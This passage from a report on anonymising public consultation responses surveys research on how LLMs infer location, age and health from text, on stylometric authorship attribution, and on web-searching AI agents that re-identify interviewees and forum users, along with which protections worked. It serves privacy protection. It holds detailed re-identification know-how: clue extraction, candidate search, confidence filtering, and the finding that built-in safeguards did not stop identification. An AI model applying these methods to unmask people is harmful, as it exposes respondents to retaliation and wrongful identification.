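Numbers can also reveal a place. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for microdata produced from social survey data* (2026), the UK civil service's advice on releasing survey data, warns that councils publish their council tax rates, so the amount someone pays may show which council they live under. Visible features of a home carry the same risk. The UK Data Service's *Disclosure Assessment* gives the example of the only house with solar panels in a small village. A scrubbing tool would not flag the phrase "our solar panels".

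Consultation forms may also ask for a postcode so that officials can separate local respondents from others. The Government Analysis Function lists the postcode as a direct identifier, alongside the name and passport number, whereas the UK Data Service's *Considerations for common indirect identifiers* lists it as an indirect one. Both classifications are reasonable, because a full UK postcode usually covers a short stretch of street but can cover a single farm. A tool that scrubs only the comment box leaves the postcode in the data. If officials need to know only whether a respondent is local, they can convert each postcode to "inside the area" or "outside the area" and delete the original.

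The Government Analysis Function normally allows no geography smaller than a region in survey files that researchers can use after signing a licence. Its case study of a culture and sport survey says that free-text answers are unsuitable for such files because respondents can write anything, and that officials should omit them or reduce them to broad categories. Researchers who use these files have promised not to identify anyone. A deployer that publishes quotations beside the name of a town is less cautious, even though its readers have made no such promise.

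### Working out a place that nobody named

A text can also reveal a location without naming it. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a commuter complains online about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, because drivers there make this unusual manoeuvre.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a post with several weak clues to the writer's city and age, neither of which it states. The writer mentions the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the sunset prayer), the price of karak tea, and watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after coming home from school. "Industrial Area" is a well-known district of Doha, and someone at school in 2010 would now be roughly 28 to 33.

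Dialect can also be a clue to location. Savarro, Zago and Zoia (2024) trained LLMs to predict the region and coordinates of Italian tweets from their regional language (*Leveraging Large Language Models to Geolocate Linguistic Variations in Social Media Posts*).

People often describe a place by its distance from somewhere else, such as "the last house before the bridge". *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can locate such descriptions, using museum records of where plants and animals were collected. One record reads "1 km N of Makarora. near Pipson Creek". Finding a location by hand takes between 5 and 90 minutes, depending on the method. After training on examples, the model placed an average of 65 per cent of records within 10 kilometres of the correct location. It did best on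 records from New York state, placing 67 per cent within one kilometre. Respondents' descriptions would probably be harder to locate, because collectors write their notes to help others find the place.

LLMs are much less precise without map data. In *Coordinates from Context*, Masis and O'Connor (2025) asked three openly available models for the positions of named places, and the average error was more than 200 kilometres. When the models received a description and the coordinates of the places it mentioned, the average error fell to between 36 and 92 kilometres. The models could work with directions and distances but could not accurately recall where places were. This offers little protection, since an attacker can look up the coordinates and put them in the prompt.

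Place names can also mislead. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) warns that place names are often ambiguous, and that a post may mention a place as a destination or a comparison. A respondent who writes "they have a night bus in Inverness" probably lives somewhere else.

Many texts contain no usable clue. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026) could assign only 34 per cent of 190,445 users of the social network Truth Social to a US state. Most of the others had never posted, but about 37,000 had posted without revealing enough to be placed. A comment that reads only "more buses on Sundays, please" reveals equally little beyond the area the consultation covers.

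### Inferring age, job and health

Attribute inference means deducing facts about an author that the text does not state. Staab and colleagues tested how well nine LLMs could infer authors' location, sex, age, education, occupation, income, place of birth and relationship status. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles. The researchers read every profile, recorded each attribute they could work out, and rated how sure they were and how hard it had been. This took about 112 hours. They kept the 1,066 answers of which they were at least "quite certain" and then had the LLMs guess the same attributes.

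GPT-4 did best, matching the researchers' answer 85.5 per cent of the time with its first guess and 95.2 per cent within three guesses. It was right about sex in 98 per cent of cases, location in 86 per cent, age in 78 per cent and income in 63 per cent. The researchers could search the web and see which forum each comment came from, while the models had only the comments. Staab and colleagues estimate that the LLM cost a hundredth as much as a person and worked 240 times faster.

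They then scrubbed the comments with Microsoft's Azure service, set to remove every location, person, organisation, date, age and number that it detected with at least moderate confidence. GPT-4's accuracy in inferring location fell from about 86 to about 55 per cent. Scrubbing worked best where the writer had stated the fact outright, cutting accuracy from 85 to 44 per cent. On the hardest cases, where a reader had to reason from hints, accuracy fell only from 69 to 62 per cent.

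These scores count only attributes that a person had already inferred. With 520 profiles and eight attributes there were 4,160 possible answers, and the researchers were confident in a quarter of them. GPT-4's correct guesses therefore cover about 22 per cent of the possible answers. Staab and colleagues had also chosen forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and each profile averaged about eleven comments, whereas a consultation response may be a single short paragraph. However, GPT-4 in 2023 was much weaker than the models available to attackers at the end of 2026.

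*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, published in April 2026, tests anonymisation tools on 675 English documents that describe 1,712 people. The documents contain 7,040 facts about these people in 15 categories, from phone numbers to nationality and job. Of the documents, 144 are rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and 531 are invented online posts. The posts average 260 characters, close to the average response in the Department for Transport's consultations. After each tool had scrubbed a text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the people in it and inferred what it could about each one. A fact counted as protected if the model could no longer infer it, and the tool got half credit if the model could give only a vaguer answer, such as "California" for "Los Angeles".

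In the court rulings, a tool built for legal text masked 94 per cent of the identifying words but protected only 33 per cent of the facts. In a test set of 151 short posts, it masked 88 per cent of the words and protected 60 per cent of the facts. GPT-4.1, instructed to redact listed categories, masked 98 per cent of the identifying words in the short posts and protected 80 per cent of the facts. Short texts give less information from which to infer facts, which is reassuring for consultations, though GPT-4.1 still left one fact in five unprotected. Many of these facts are minor, and the score gives someone's sex the same weight as their passport number.

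Respondents may want to keep their health private more than anything else, and what they ask for can reveal it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with AI assistants that knew a user's medical, religious or financial circumstances. The assistant answered a routine message, for example about a hotel booking, and a separate LLM read only that exchange and guessed the sensitive fact. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named the fact directly in less than 1 per cent of cases, but the separate LLM's first guess was still right in 21, 15 and 13 per cent respectively.

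The clues were in practical requests. A fridge for medicine suggested diabetes, low-salt food suggested high blood pressure, and pasteurised food with extra legroom suggested pregnancy. A bus passenger who asks for a stop near a public toilet gives a similar hint. Huang and colleagues subtracted the guesses that were right even when the assistant knew nothing sensitive, so luck does not explain the results. But they had the assistant write each message five times and counted a leak if any version revealed the fact, so the rate is higher than it would be for a single message. The messages were also machine-written, and a person may reveal more or less.

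Weaker models can infer personal details that the text does not support. *Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies LLMs small enough to run on an ordinary computer and uses the term "ghost leaks" for inferences that are invented or reveal almost nothing. A deployer that uses such a model to find risky responses should expect false alarms, and a curious reader who uses one may become confident about something untrue.

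### People whom the author describes

Some submissions contain more information about other people than about their author. For example, someone objecting to a hostel may accuse a neighbour of dealing drugs, and the neighbour may never learn of the accusation.

Removing other people's names often does little to hide them, because the author still mentions their job or relationship. "The head teacher", "my ex-husband" and "the consultant who saw me on 3 May" each identify one person to anyone who knows the school, the family or the clinic. Groups can be nearly as revealing, since "the night staff on Ward 6" may be four people. The April 2026 study left out groups unless the text gave a number, so it may understate this risk.

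Identifying one member of a household helps to identify the others. The Government Analysis Function warns that households are easier to recognise than individuals, because in most households above a modest size the members' ages and sexes form a unique combination, even without a location. A respondent who mentions three sons and a mother-in-law in the same house has provided much of that combination. In Port Carrow, a sentence such as "my husband drives the 14" would point to a couple, and a villager who recognised either of them would know who the other was.

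A tool can protect the author of a text better than the other people mentioned in it. The April 2026 study tested a method that repeatedly edits a text to stop an LLM from inferring facts about one chosen person. In the court rulings, this was the person bringing the case. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the editing, it protected 47 per cent of the facts about that person, but only 36 per cent of the facts about everyone in the ruling. GPT-4.1 with the simple redaction instruction, which did not single out one person, protected 67 per cent of the facts about everyone.

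In the short posts, by contrast, the editing protected people in general better than the author, by 6 to 9 percentage points. The researchers explain that short posts describe other people through the author's own life, so changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others" hides Lisa as well. A brief response about a family's bus journey probably works the same way. A three-page complaint about a hospital stay that mentions a dozen members of staff is more like a court ruling.

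The UK Data Service advises researchers to consider removing entire passages where disclosure could cause harm. Its examples include health information about someone other than the speaker, possibly defamatory statements, and references to ongoing legal proceedings. Deployers could apply the same list to quotations.

### From a right guess to the right person

Correctly inferring a respondent's age, sex or town does not by itself identify them. Suppose a model correctly works out that a respondent is a woman aged 45 to 54 in a town of 20,000. If that age group makes up 14 per cent of the population, about 1,400 women fit the description. Benchmarks that report the share of attributes guessed correctly therefore overstate the risk of identification from an ordinary comment. Krčo and colleagues' population-based score avoids this problem, and their results show that the risk grows as details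 accumulate. With nine indirect identifiers in a text, the attacker still singled out 60 per cent of people after Presidio had scrubbed it.

In other ways, the tests understate the danger. They cover a fixed set of attributes, which leaves out details such as being the village's only midwife or having survived a ferry accident. They also start from a very large population. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) points out that the risk depends on the population a dataset comes from, so people in a collection of brain tumour scans are easier to identify than people in a general study. Similarly, a consultation on closing a clinic for a rare disease draws on a few hundred patients and their families, many of whom may know one another.

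Identification is also easier when someone knows that a particular person took part, which the Government Analysis Function calls response knowledge. Without it, an attacker who finds one wheelchair-using teacher in the file cannot be sure who she is, because another may live in the town and not have responded. A colleague who has heard the teacher say that she sent in a comment can identify her if she is the only such teacher among the responses. People often say publicly that they have responded to a consultation, and campaigners urge each other to do it.

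A deployer can do a rough version of the population count itself. An official or an LLM lists the details in each response in a sample, and census tables show roughly how many local residents share the common ones, such as age band and occupation. The tables don't cover unusual details, such as having survived the ferry accident, so someone with local knowledge has to estimate how many people share those.

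The Government Analysis Function warns that a false identification can also have a serious impact on the person wrongly named, especially if it connects them to sensitive information. For example, if a hospital complaint seems to come from one of two patients and ward staff pick the wrong one, staff may treat her more coldly at her next appointment.

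## Identification from writing style

Deleting every name, place and identifying detail from a comment still leaves the author's writing habits, such as typing "cannot" instead of "can't" or never using commas. Stylometry measures such habits to tell who wrote a text, or whether two texts share an author. Scrubbing tools do not check for these habits, so the masked version of Margaret Ellery's submission has the same style as the original.

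### From a text to a score

Stylometric software first turns a text into numbers. Older programs do this by counting function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "because" that people use whatever the subject. In 1963 Mosteller and Wallace counted 70 of them to work out whether Madison or Hamilton wrote twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*, as *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) recounts. These programs also count punctuation marks, capitals and sequences of two to four characters, which pick up word endings and spelling habits such as "definately".

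Newer programs use a neural network that converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The network is trained on pairs of texts by the same author and learns to give those pairs similar vectors and texts by different people dissimilar ones. LUAR, a model used in several of the tests below, works this way. Nobody chooses the features, so it is hard to say which writing habits a vector reflects.

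The software then compares the anonymous text with texts whose authors the searcher already knows, and scores each comparison. Someone has to set the threshold score for a match. A lower threshold catches more true matches but also produces more false ones.

The threshold's role depends on the task. Suppose a hospital knows that one of eight nurses on a ward wrote an anonymous complaint, and it has old emails from all eight. The software can pick the nurse whose emails score highest, without a threshold. If a patient's relative might have written the complaint, the software must also be able to return "none of these", or it will name a nurse even when a relative wrote it. A third task, verification, is deciding whether the same person wrote two texts, which doesn't require knowing who that person is. Most experiments guarantee that the true author is on the list, so their results look better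 than those of a real search would.

### Why the candidate pool matters

The candidate pool is the group of people someone searches to find the author. Suppose a tool wrongly matches a response to 1 per cent of the people who did not write it. In a pool of 50,000, it produces about 500 wrong matches, so even if it also finds the true author, she is one of about 500 names. On the ward, it would usually produce no wrong matches.

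Linking all the responses in a file to each other is harder still. There are about 1.25 billion pairs among 50,000 responses, so the same tool would wrongly join 12.5 million of them. Raising the threshold reduces the false matches but makes the tool miss more true ones.

In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), three openly available LLMs had to pick a text's author from a list of labels, without any known writing by the candidates to compare. The best model did only slightly better than guessing. It was right 43.3 per cent of the time with three candidates and 8.0 per cent with fifteen, while guessing would score 33.3 and 6.7 per cent. Accuracy is much higher when known writing is available. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a method that was right about 85 per cent of the time among ten people who wrote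 film reviews or blogs, using one known text for each.

### Matching blogs among 100,000 authors

Before 2012, researchers had distinguished about 300 authors by style alone. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, tested this with up to 100,000. They took three posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and had software look for the blog they came from. The software compared about 1,200 features chosen to depend little on what the posts were about.

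Narayanan's blog post about the work, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), reports that the first guess was right 20 per cent of the time, against one in 100,000 for a random guess. The right blog was among the top 20 guesses in 35 per cent of cases. For authors with 40 to 50 known posts, rather than the average of 20, the first guess was right 30 to 35 per cent of the time.

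The researchers also set the software to give no name when its confidence was low. It then named the right author for only about 10 per cent of the blogs, but 80 per cent of the names it gave were right. Its user could therefore usually tell when it had identified the right author, as the EDPB's test requires.

People rarely write to the council the way they write elsewhere, so a harder experiment is more relevant to consultations. The team used Google profiles to find about 2,000 pairs of blogs, each pair written by one person, though the two blogs might differ in subject and tone. It then used one blog from each pair to search for the other. Accuracy fell to about 12 per cent.

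Narayanan expected investigators to treat the output as a shortlist and narrow it using other clues, such as location. If a submission mentions living on the 14 bus route, for example, that detail could reduce a shortlist of twenty people from across the country to one. Writing style and the details left in the text therefore pose a greater risk of identification together than separately.

### What newer models can do

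Trained LLMs are now much better at recognising an author across subjects. Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, trained models on nearly 200,000 authors, using two texts from each that differed as much as possible in subject. One model quickly picks the 100 texts in a large pool that are most likely to be by the anonymous author, and a slower one then compares each with the anonymous text and reranks them.

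They tested the system on data from HIATUS, a research programme of the US intelligence agencies, in which the anonymous text and the known texts always differ in genre and topic. For example, the system had to match a how-to guide about curtains to a news story about an earthquake. With texts of around 580 words and a pool of more than 31,000, it placed a text by the right author among its top eight matches 48 per cent of the time. With texts of around 200 words and a pool of about 7,400, it did so 68 per cent of the time. The best earlier system managed 26 and 34 per cent respectively. Methods that match by vocabulary or meaning almost never succeeded, so the system must be using something other than subject matter.

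The second result does not mean that shorter texts are easier to attribute. The pool was smaller, and the 37 people to be identified had written 17 texts each on average, so each search had many correct answers to find. Agarwal and colleagues also doubt earlier tests in which LLMs seemed to recognise authors without special training. Public collections such as the Enron emails may have been in the models' original training data, and people tend to write repeatedly about the same topics.

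### Short comments and few known texts

The HIATUS texts are far longer than a typical 40-word consultation response. Margaret Ellery's 34 words include "the" four times, or 12 per cent. One more "the" would make it 14 per cent, so the rate is a very weak guide to how she usually writes. Most features that a program might count do not occur in her submission.

*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) measured the effect of text length across ten languages. In its search test, 50 systems with no special training for the task searched 21,808 candidate texts for one by the same author as a given text. In its verification test, the systems decided whether pairs of texts shared an author. The table gives the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Each figure is for the best system at that length. Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads,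 and 100 tokens are roughly 75 English words.

| Length of text | Same author in top five | Verification error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 tokens | 18.7% | 10.4% |
| 11 to 100 tokens | 22.0% | 7.8% |
| 101 to 500 tokens | 43.9% | 6.0% |
| Over 500 tokens | 54.3% | 4.8% |

A typical consultation response belongs in the second row. The error rates are probably higher among English responses to one consultation, because non-matching pairs in the test could be in two different languages, which makes them easy to tell apart. If pairs follow the benchmark's overall mix, about seven in eight non-matching pairs are in different languages. Even at an error rate of 7.8 per cent, a search among 50,000 people would produce 3,900 false matches.

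The type of text also made a large difference. The best system ranked other work by the same author among its top five matches for 84 per cent of research papers, but for 12 per cent of shopping reviews and 9 per cent of reviews of films and other media. Of these, reviews are probably the closest to consultation comments, because they are brief opinions on a shared subject.

Attribution improves with more texts known to be by the author, but the gains diminish. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, gave GPT-4.1 measurements such as sentence length and vocabulary size, then had it judge whether a particular journalist had written an article. Its F1 score rose from 0.67 with 10 known articles to 0.80 with 200 and 0.83 with 500, and most of the gain came before 300. Jacques Savoy, whom *Occluded Oculus* (2026) cites, estimates that a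 confident attribution needs around 10,000 words, which is the length of about 250 average consultation responses.

Zhang and Zhang also tested the agent without a ready-made collection of texts by known authors. It searched the web for 20 possible authors of each article, but the true author was among them only 1.2 per cent of the time, and the agent never named the right one. With a database of articles by many journalists, the shortlist included the true author 78 per cent of the time, and the agent's first choice was right in 7.8 per cent of cases. Journalists regularly publish under their own names, so known texts by a member of the public would presumably be even harder to find. LLM pipelines that match online accounts rely heavily on facts as well as style.

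### The public body already holds the letters

A council may already hold signed planning objections, housing complaints and emails about missed bins from a resident who responds to its consultation. Even if it deletes the list linking codes to names and declares the responses anonymous, it can still compare their writing style with that of the signed documents. Its LLM supplier, which receives only the coded responses, does not have those documents.

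The closest test of this situation uses posts on a university's course forums. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who has other posts by every student and tries to identify who wrote a particular post by ranking all 6,231 candidates. They measured the attacker's success by mean reciprocal rank, the average of scores that are 1 when the true author is ranked first, a half for second, a third for third, and so on. Using LUAR, the attacker achieved about 70 times the score expected from random ranking.

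The strongest method scored about 0.1, which is seventy times chance because random ranking among 6,231 people scores very little. A method would get that score if it ranked the true author first one time in ten and far down the list otherwise. The two weaker methods scored 10 and 6 times chance. The attacker had little text to work with, since the whole collection held about 10,000 posts by more than 7,000 students. Some of the success may come from subject matter, because a student's posts tend to concern the same courses.

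People who write regularly are easier to identify. Someone who sends the council a two-page letter every month for a year has supplied roughly Savoy's 10,000 words. An official who has dealt with those letters may well recognise the writer by the underlining and capitals, without any software.

An employer that runs an "anonymous" staff survey is even better placed to identify writers, because it has few candidates and many texts they are known to have written. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested 20 users of the Enron email system. A model that counted characters and words identified the sender of a message 94 per cent of the time, and 85 per cent after the researchers removed signatures and quoted text. Formal house style may not protect staff either. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) found that individual analysts' styles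 remained recognisable across an institution's different document formats. An employer would be less accurate with survey answers, though, because they are much shorter than emails or reports.

Using the same code for a respondent across several consultations adds to the risk, because anyone who holds the file can pool that person's texts. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) measured how well software could tell whether two bundles of texts had the same author. The score was the chance that the software rated a same-author pair above a different-author pair, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. For Reddit posts, the score was 52 per cent with one text in each bundle, 61 per cent with two and 73 per cent with four. For blogs, it rose from 65 per cent with one text to 73 per cent with four.

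Officials sometimes have a good reason to keep the same code for a person across consultations, such as following how a patient's opinion of a service changes, but they then hold a growing sample of that patient's writing. A deployer can avoid this by issuing a new code for each consultation.

### Campaign templates and AI drafts

Stylometry can't distinguish between people who submit the same campaign template, because the style is that of whoever wrote the template. A supporter who adds a sentence of her own reveals a little, but a single sentence is the hardest length of text to attribute by style.

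Templates can also cause false matches. Two copies of the same paragraph would get a nearly perfect score, so a program used to find several responses by one person would attribute the whole campaign to one author. An official trying to detect people who responded twice would first need to set the copied text aside, as the Single Resolution Board did with its identical comments.

Drafting with an LLM weakens the signal in a different way. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows until the drafts sounded like themselves. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's style, but the results were still closer to the AI's style and to other people's edited drafts than to the person's unaided writing. Participants mostly thought the edited drafts sounded like them.

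*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared 45,000 human and AI texts with more than 270,000 that an LLM had edited, and found a consistent style only in the text that AI had written from scratch. A respondent probably keeps much of her own style if an LLM only fixes her spelling, but very little if it drafts the submission from an instruction such as "write to the council about the 14 bus". Even then, if her instruction mentions that she is the village midwife, the draft will mention it too. It is unclear how many respondents use LLMs in either way.

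### How much style survives a machine paraphrase

Malik and Awan also had a small LLM rewrite messages for clarity and professionalism, then checked whether LUAR, which had learned each author's style from unaltered texts, could still identify who wrote them. Messages in the study averaged 190 words.

| Texts | Number of authors | Correct before rewriting | Correct after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
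| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Workplace emails | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% |

The journalists remained easy to identify because each covered a fixed subject, which paraphrasing preserves. The model that counts characters and words held up better than LUAR on the blogs too, falling from 81 to 42.5 per cent, because it relies partly on words that reveal the topic. In a consultation, submissions from someone who always writes about the same crossing would remain easy to link, however thoroughly a machine rewrote them.

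Combining several messages by the same author still helped an attacker a little. Among 20 bloggers, eight original messages were enough to identify every author. With rewritten messages, accuracy levelled off at about 50 per cent, ten times better than chance, however many the attacker combined. Grammar correction alone gave much less protection, and a conventional grammar tool lowered LUAR's accuracy by only 15 points.

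In other tests too, paraphrase reduced the signal without removing it. In the student forum data, an ordinary LLM paraphrase lowered the attacker's score from 70 to 21 times chance. In Zhang and Zhang's news data, it cut the share of articles for which the agent's top three guesses included the true author from 15.6 to 3.5 per cent. But when the agent only had to say whether one particular journalist had written the article, its F1 score fell only from 0.83 to 0.76. Zhang and Zhang explain that a simple paraphrase often keeps the sentence structure. Instructions aimed at the features that gave the author away lowered the score to 0.56, so targeted rewriting is a more promising safeguard.

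These experiments may overstate the protection. Malik and Awan's attacker learned only from original texts. An attacker who knew which model a deployer used for rewriting could put the known letters through the same model and compare the results with the rewritten submissions.

People can also disguise their own style, though few would think to when answering a bus survey. Brennan et al. (2012) found that untrained writers who tried reduced the accuracy of the identification methods of the time from over 95 per cent to chance.

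### Confirming a guess

A respondent who writes 40 words in a large consultation cannot realistically be identified from style alone. The best systems usually fail on texts that short, even when the pool is guaranteed to contain another text by the same author. None of the experiments used consultation responses.

A match on writing style is much more likely to be right when somebody already has a few suspects. AuthBench suggests that, for very short texts, a tool might recognise the true author about 90 per cent of the time and wrongly match about 10 per cent of other people. If such a tool matched a text to one person picked at random from 50,000 possible authors, the match would be right about once in 5,600 times. But if a ward manager is sure that one of four nurses wrote a complaint, and thinks all four equally likely, a match to one of them raises the chance that she wrote it from 25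 to 75 per cent.

The manager narrowed down who wrote the complaint mainly by knowing who was on shift, which the complaint itself probably revealed. Removing that detail would protect the nurse more than disguising her prose. A 75 per cent chance also means that one such match in four points to the wrong nurse, and a manager may treat a computer's score as proof.

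## Experiments in which AI agents re-identify authors

Comparing writing styles works best for someone who already suspects a few people. A stranger with a scrubbed text and no suspects must first find candidates, which used to take hours of searching. In 2026 several research teams tested whether an LLM with web search could do that work. This possibility led the EDPB to single out agentic AI in its draft guidelines.

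### Four stages from text to name

The systems differ in detail but go through the same stages. An LLM extracts clues from the text, such as an occupation, a place or a project. It searches the web for people or documents that fit, then checks which of their details match the text and which conflict with it. Finally, it estimates its confidence and either gives a name or gives no name.

Judging confidence in a match matters as much as searching for one, because an agent that always gives a name will often be wrong, and its user can't tell which names to believe. Researchers therefore report recall, the share of targets that the agent names correctly, and precision, the share of its names that are right. Both measures count people instead of identifiers.

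### Scientists interviewed about their work

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. The company had removed names, publication titles and some other details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used the interviews with 125 scientists to test whether AI agents could re-identify the interviewees.

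Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, first had a model pick out the interviews that mentioned published work, which left 24. An agent then searched for publications that matched each description and rated its confidence in each match. Seven interviews had matches with the highest rating. Li compared the methods, results, timeline and team in each of these interviews with those in the publication, and accepted six of the matches. The seventh scientist seemed to be describing a project still under review, though the agent had found related papers by an overlapping group of authors.

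The six matches are 25 per cent of the 24, and about 5 per cent of all the scientists in the set. A match to a work with one author identifies the scientist, while a match to a paper with several authors narrows an interview down to a small group. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li had no list of participants, so the six matches rest on Li's own reading, and the people the agent missed can't be counted. Li also didn't measure how a human searcher would have done.

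In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran a different agent on the same set, choosing 33 scientists who had talked about past research. The agent named 11 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and accepted nine, a precision of 82 per cent. They rejected two because the transcripts contradicted the career of the person named. A third team, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also confirmed six scientists but could not tell whether they were the same six as Li's, since neither team discloses names. The similar counts suggest that the result does not depend on one team's software, although all three teams had to judge their own matches.

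Li reported the findings to Anthropic within a day of the release. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their transcripts published and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". However, the script for the general workforce interviews included an assurance that what people shared "won't be personally attributed to you". *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (Northeastern University, 2026) reports an Anthropic spokesperson's statement that the company follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research where people expect anonymity. Consultation respondents who read that their answers will be "anonymised" usually expect anonymity.

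Li expects more interviews to become traceable as the scientists publish work that was in progress when they were interviewed. A submission can also become traceable later. A response written in March may match nothing online until the local paper profiles its author in June.

### Hacker News users and their LinkedIn profiles

To measure the agent's success, Lermen and colleagues needed people whose identity they already knew, so they found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn page. An LLM summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, usernames, personal web addresses and other details that directly identified the person. They kept employers, universities, towns and interests. The agent received only this summary.

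The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67 per cent). It named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for 86, so its precision was 90 per cent. The published counts leave one user unaccounted for. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The same approach did less well on Reddit. Among 25 users of academic forums, the agent named 13 correctly and five wrongly. Among 36 users of a careers forum for software engineers, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. Lermen and colleagues think many of the careers posts contained nothing distinctive once the direct identifiers were removed.

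The agent experiments had no baseline, so the team built a separate test without web search. The task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 per cent of the matches were right, the LLM system found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. An older method, adapted from a 2008 attack on film ratings that Netflix had published, found 0.1 per cent.

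The size of the candidate pool affected this system far less than it affects methods that rely on writing style. At 90 per cent precision, the system found 68 per cent of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent among 89,000. Career details rule out most people, whereas thousands may share a stylistic habit such as avoiding commas.

People who link their accounts have shown that they don't mind being recognised, and they may write more freely about themselves. Lermen and colleagues accept that this probably inflates the recall they measured. They argue that precision should carry over to other people, because a well-calibrated agent should not guess wrongly more often about an average user.

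### What web search adds

In *AGENTDOXX*, published in October, Wen and Li (2026) tested that kind of claim on a larger scale. They selected 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names and linked to web pages about themselves. For each person, an LLM used facts from those pages to write an invented interview about AI at work, modelled on Anthropic's. Reviewers then removed names and other direct identifiers. Thirty human judges tried to tell a sample of these interviews from real ones and were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Because Wen and Li knew who each interview was based on, they could use software to score every answer.

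Wen and Li compared 15 configurations, meaning models with particular settings, and blocked search results from the Reddit forum that the people came from. The best five configurations named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of interviews. Three used the commercial models Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra on its highest reasoning setting. The other two used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which are free to download. Wen and Li report running time instead of price, and the best five took between 41 seconds and just over four minutes per interview on average. The safeguards that companies build into their models did not prevent identification in any of these studies.

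Four models also attempted the task without web search. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash identified between 15 and 28 per cent of the people using only what they had learned in training, while the older and smaller GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8 per cent. Search raised the identification rates of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash by at least 19 percentage points each. It also gave them evidence that made them confident more often. Kimi K3 made a confident identification in 39 per cent of interviews with search and 12 per cent without it, and over 93 per cent of these identifications were correct in both conditions.

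In about half of its successes, Kimi K3 seems to have guessed the name first and used search to check it. When the researchers repeated those interviews without search, it still named the right person in 81 per cent of them. Guessing first depends on the person having appeared in the training data, which is plausible for a journalist or a film-maker but much less likely for most people who answer a bus survey. To identify them, an agent would have to rely on what it could find by searching.

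The agents' main difficulty was finding a page that named the right person. When a search result did name the right person, the agents identified them 91 per cent of the time, but even the best configuration returned such a result in only 53 per cent of interviews. A respondent whose name appears on no relevant page is therefore fairly safe from this method, however capable the model.

The agents' confidence ratings helped to show which names were right. Of all the names that the six strongest configurations suggested, between 18 and 45 per cent were right, but for names rated with high or very high confidence, the figure was between 89 and 97 per cent. An attacker could therefore usually tell which names to trust, as the EDPB's test requires. Some other models' ratings were less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was right 97 per cent of the time when its confidence was "very high" and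 44 per cent when it was "high".

Failed re-identification can also harm people. When the right person was among the search results but the agent chose another answer, it named a specific wrong person in 82 per cent of cases.

### Which protections worked

Wen and Li then tried to protect 143 of the interviews, each of which at least one configuration had identified. The table shows the percentage that agents still identified after each kind of protection, both on average across 12 configurations and for Kimi K3, one of the strongest.

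| Protection | Characters changed | Average identified | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Presidio masks names and other entities | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Presidio, then an LLM paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Paraphrase of identifying passages only | 0.91% | 48.4% | 71.3% |
| Deletion of identifying passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| Replacement of true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
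| Instruction to the agent to respect privacy | None | 21.6% | 7.0% |

Masking names helped least, because the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a period of years. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) reports a similar result for real interviews, where agents still identified 26 to 40 of 53 people after software had removed the names.

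Replacing true details with false ones prevented every agent from identifying the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews. In the other interviews, some agents noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and still named the right person. A council couldn't use this method because its officials would be planning services such as buses with false information.

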